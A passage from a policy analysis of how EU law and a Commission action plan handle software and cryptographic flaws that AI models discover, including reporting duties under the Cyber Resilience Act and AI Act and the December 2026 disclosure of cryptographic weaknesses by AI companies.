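| The AI model finds the flaw | The developer | None |
| The developer reports it privately | The German manufacturer | None |
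| The manufacturer publishes a patch | Everyone, including attackers | None |
| Attackers use the flaw on unpatched gateways | The manufacturer, if it notices | The manufacturer must warn the German response team and ENISA |
| An attack seriously disrupts the hospital | The hospital | The hospital must warn the Belgian authorities within 24 hours |

If attackers never use the flaw, no European authority has to be told about it before the patch comes out. If they do use it, the German response team normally passes the warning to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, including Belgium. It also gives the authority that supervises such products the information it needs. The Belgian team can then tell the hospital to disconnect the gateway until there is a patch.

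The manufacturer does not have to say at any stage that an AI model found the flaw, or inform the AI Office. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must report serious incidents involving its own model, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But finding a flaw in somebody else's product is not such an incident. If the attackers used another company's model, or a downloaded one, the developer that found the flaw would have nothing to report.

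The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices such as infusion pumps and scanners, which have their own EU rules. Many products also contain open-source components whose volunteer maintainers have no reporting duty. The Commission cites an industry analysis that found high-risk or critical flaws in 88 per cent of the healthcare software it examined. By the end of 2026, ENISA is due to start a pilot campaign that pairs important open-source projects with sponsors, who could lend a project a programmer or give it access to an AI model.

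The Commission could give authorities earlier warning without a new law, because the Cyber Resilience Act already lets anyone report a flaw voluntarily to a national response team or ENISA. The Blueprint could ask developers to do this for flaws in equipment that hospitals and power companies rely on. If the report named the product but left out the exploit, ENISA could help find the right contact at a manufacturer that did not answer.

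Earlier reporting is also risky because each additional recipient can leak or exploit an unfixed flaw. In 2023 about 50 security experts wrote an open letter against the 24-hour rule, warning that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves and intelligence services. Legislators kept the rule but let response teams delay passing on a report for security reasons. The same caution would be wise for flaws that developers report voluntarily.

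### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency still told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

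Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly informed the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement mentions no European authority, and they are not publishing their methods or an exact timeline.

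Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not give a date for the briefing or name the algorithms affected.

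No public record shows that the Commission, ENISA or any EU country's cyber agency knew before 2 December. Germany's BSI recommended a rapid switch to post-quantum methods at about the same time (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026), but it could have been reacting to the American announcement. Some EU governments may also have received a secret briefing, since the British briefing became known only when Whitehouse mentioned it.

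No EU rule clearly required anyone to tell them. The AI Act's duties probably did not apply because the models were unreleased, and discovering a weakness does not count as an accident. The Cyber Resilience Act covers product flaws that attackers are already exploiting. These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no single manufacturer is responsible, and neither the companies nor the agencies have said that anyone has used them in an attack.

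European authorities can act without the details because the recommended remedy is public, but they have to decide which systems to change first. If they knew which algorithm was weak and how much effort an attack took, they could start with the systems in the most danger. Post-quantum methods mainly replace public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and check each other's identity. Both computers must support a new method before they can use it, so replacing the old one takes much longer than installing a patch. Hospitals have a particular reason to worry, because a thief can record encrypted medical data today and read it when an attack becomes practical.

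Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. EU governments agreed in 2025 that high-risk systems should switch by the end of 2030, at least three and a half years later. National officials cannot tell whether the companies are being especially careful or know something that makes 2030 too late.

Some secrecy is justified because naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the lack of solid information causes panic, which makes a major upgrade expensive. Soghoian, an American privacy and security researcher, wants cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to discuss them. He also wants NIST, the American civilian standards body, to speak for the government instead of the National Security Agency. That agency both protects American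 codes and breaks foreign ones, so other countries cannot be sure which task shapes its advice. Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, report that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge whether their systems are secure.

The Commission's plan would not have closed this gap, because the Blueprint's early notice covers programmes for access to models, and in this case a company had made a discovery with a model it had not offered to anyone. The Commission could extend the notice to discoveries that affect technology used across Europe. But the companies settled the disclosure with their own government, which would probably have decided whom to tell anyway. EU countries therefore also need an agreement with Washington that names a few cleared recipients, perhaps at ENISA and the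 larger national agencies.

Europe could also look for such weaknesses itself. European cryptographers helped design several of the post-quantum standards, and they could use open-weight models on public computers. They may need open-weight models because Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their own models from helping with new attacks on common encryption. Those safeguards could also hinder honest research.

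### Asking with better paperwork

Critics of the Action Plan say it leaves Europe asking for permission. Euronews (2026) describes Brussels as reduced to negotiating access with the United States. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said the dependency was mainly about the infrastructure behind the models and that too few European companies worked at the frontier. A guidance document does not reduce that dependency or increase the number of European companies at the frontier.

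The plan's timing is another weakness. If the evaluation capacity opens in mid-2027, that will be about 15 months after the launch of Mythos Preview. At the pace AISI has measured, models would by then be able to complete hacking tasks about nine times as long as at the launch. The capacity will also need time to build test networks and gain developers' trust, which took AISI years.

The Commission calls the plan an "initial and targeted response" and says Europe should also build its own frontier models. It can answer the charge of slowness by pointing out that organisations do not have to wait for the Blueprint. It advises them to start finding and fixing flaws with available AI, including open-source models. As for legal force, Virkkunen says the EU's existing laws are a strong foundation. But the AI Act only lets the Commission inspect a model, while the Blueprint is meant to help hospitals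 and power companies use one.

Those users need Washington's cooperation as well as the developer's. Three days after the June order, Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). If European agencies used the Blueprint's criteria to approve specific organisations and checked their security every year, the Commission could back that appeal with a list of trusted users for Washington to exempt from any future order.
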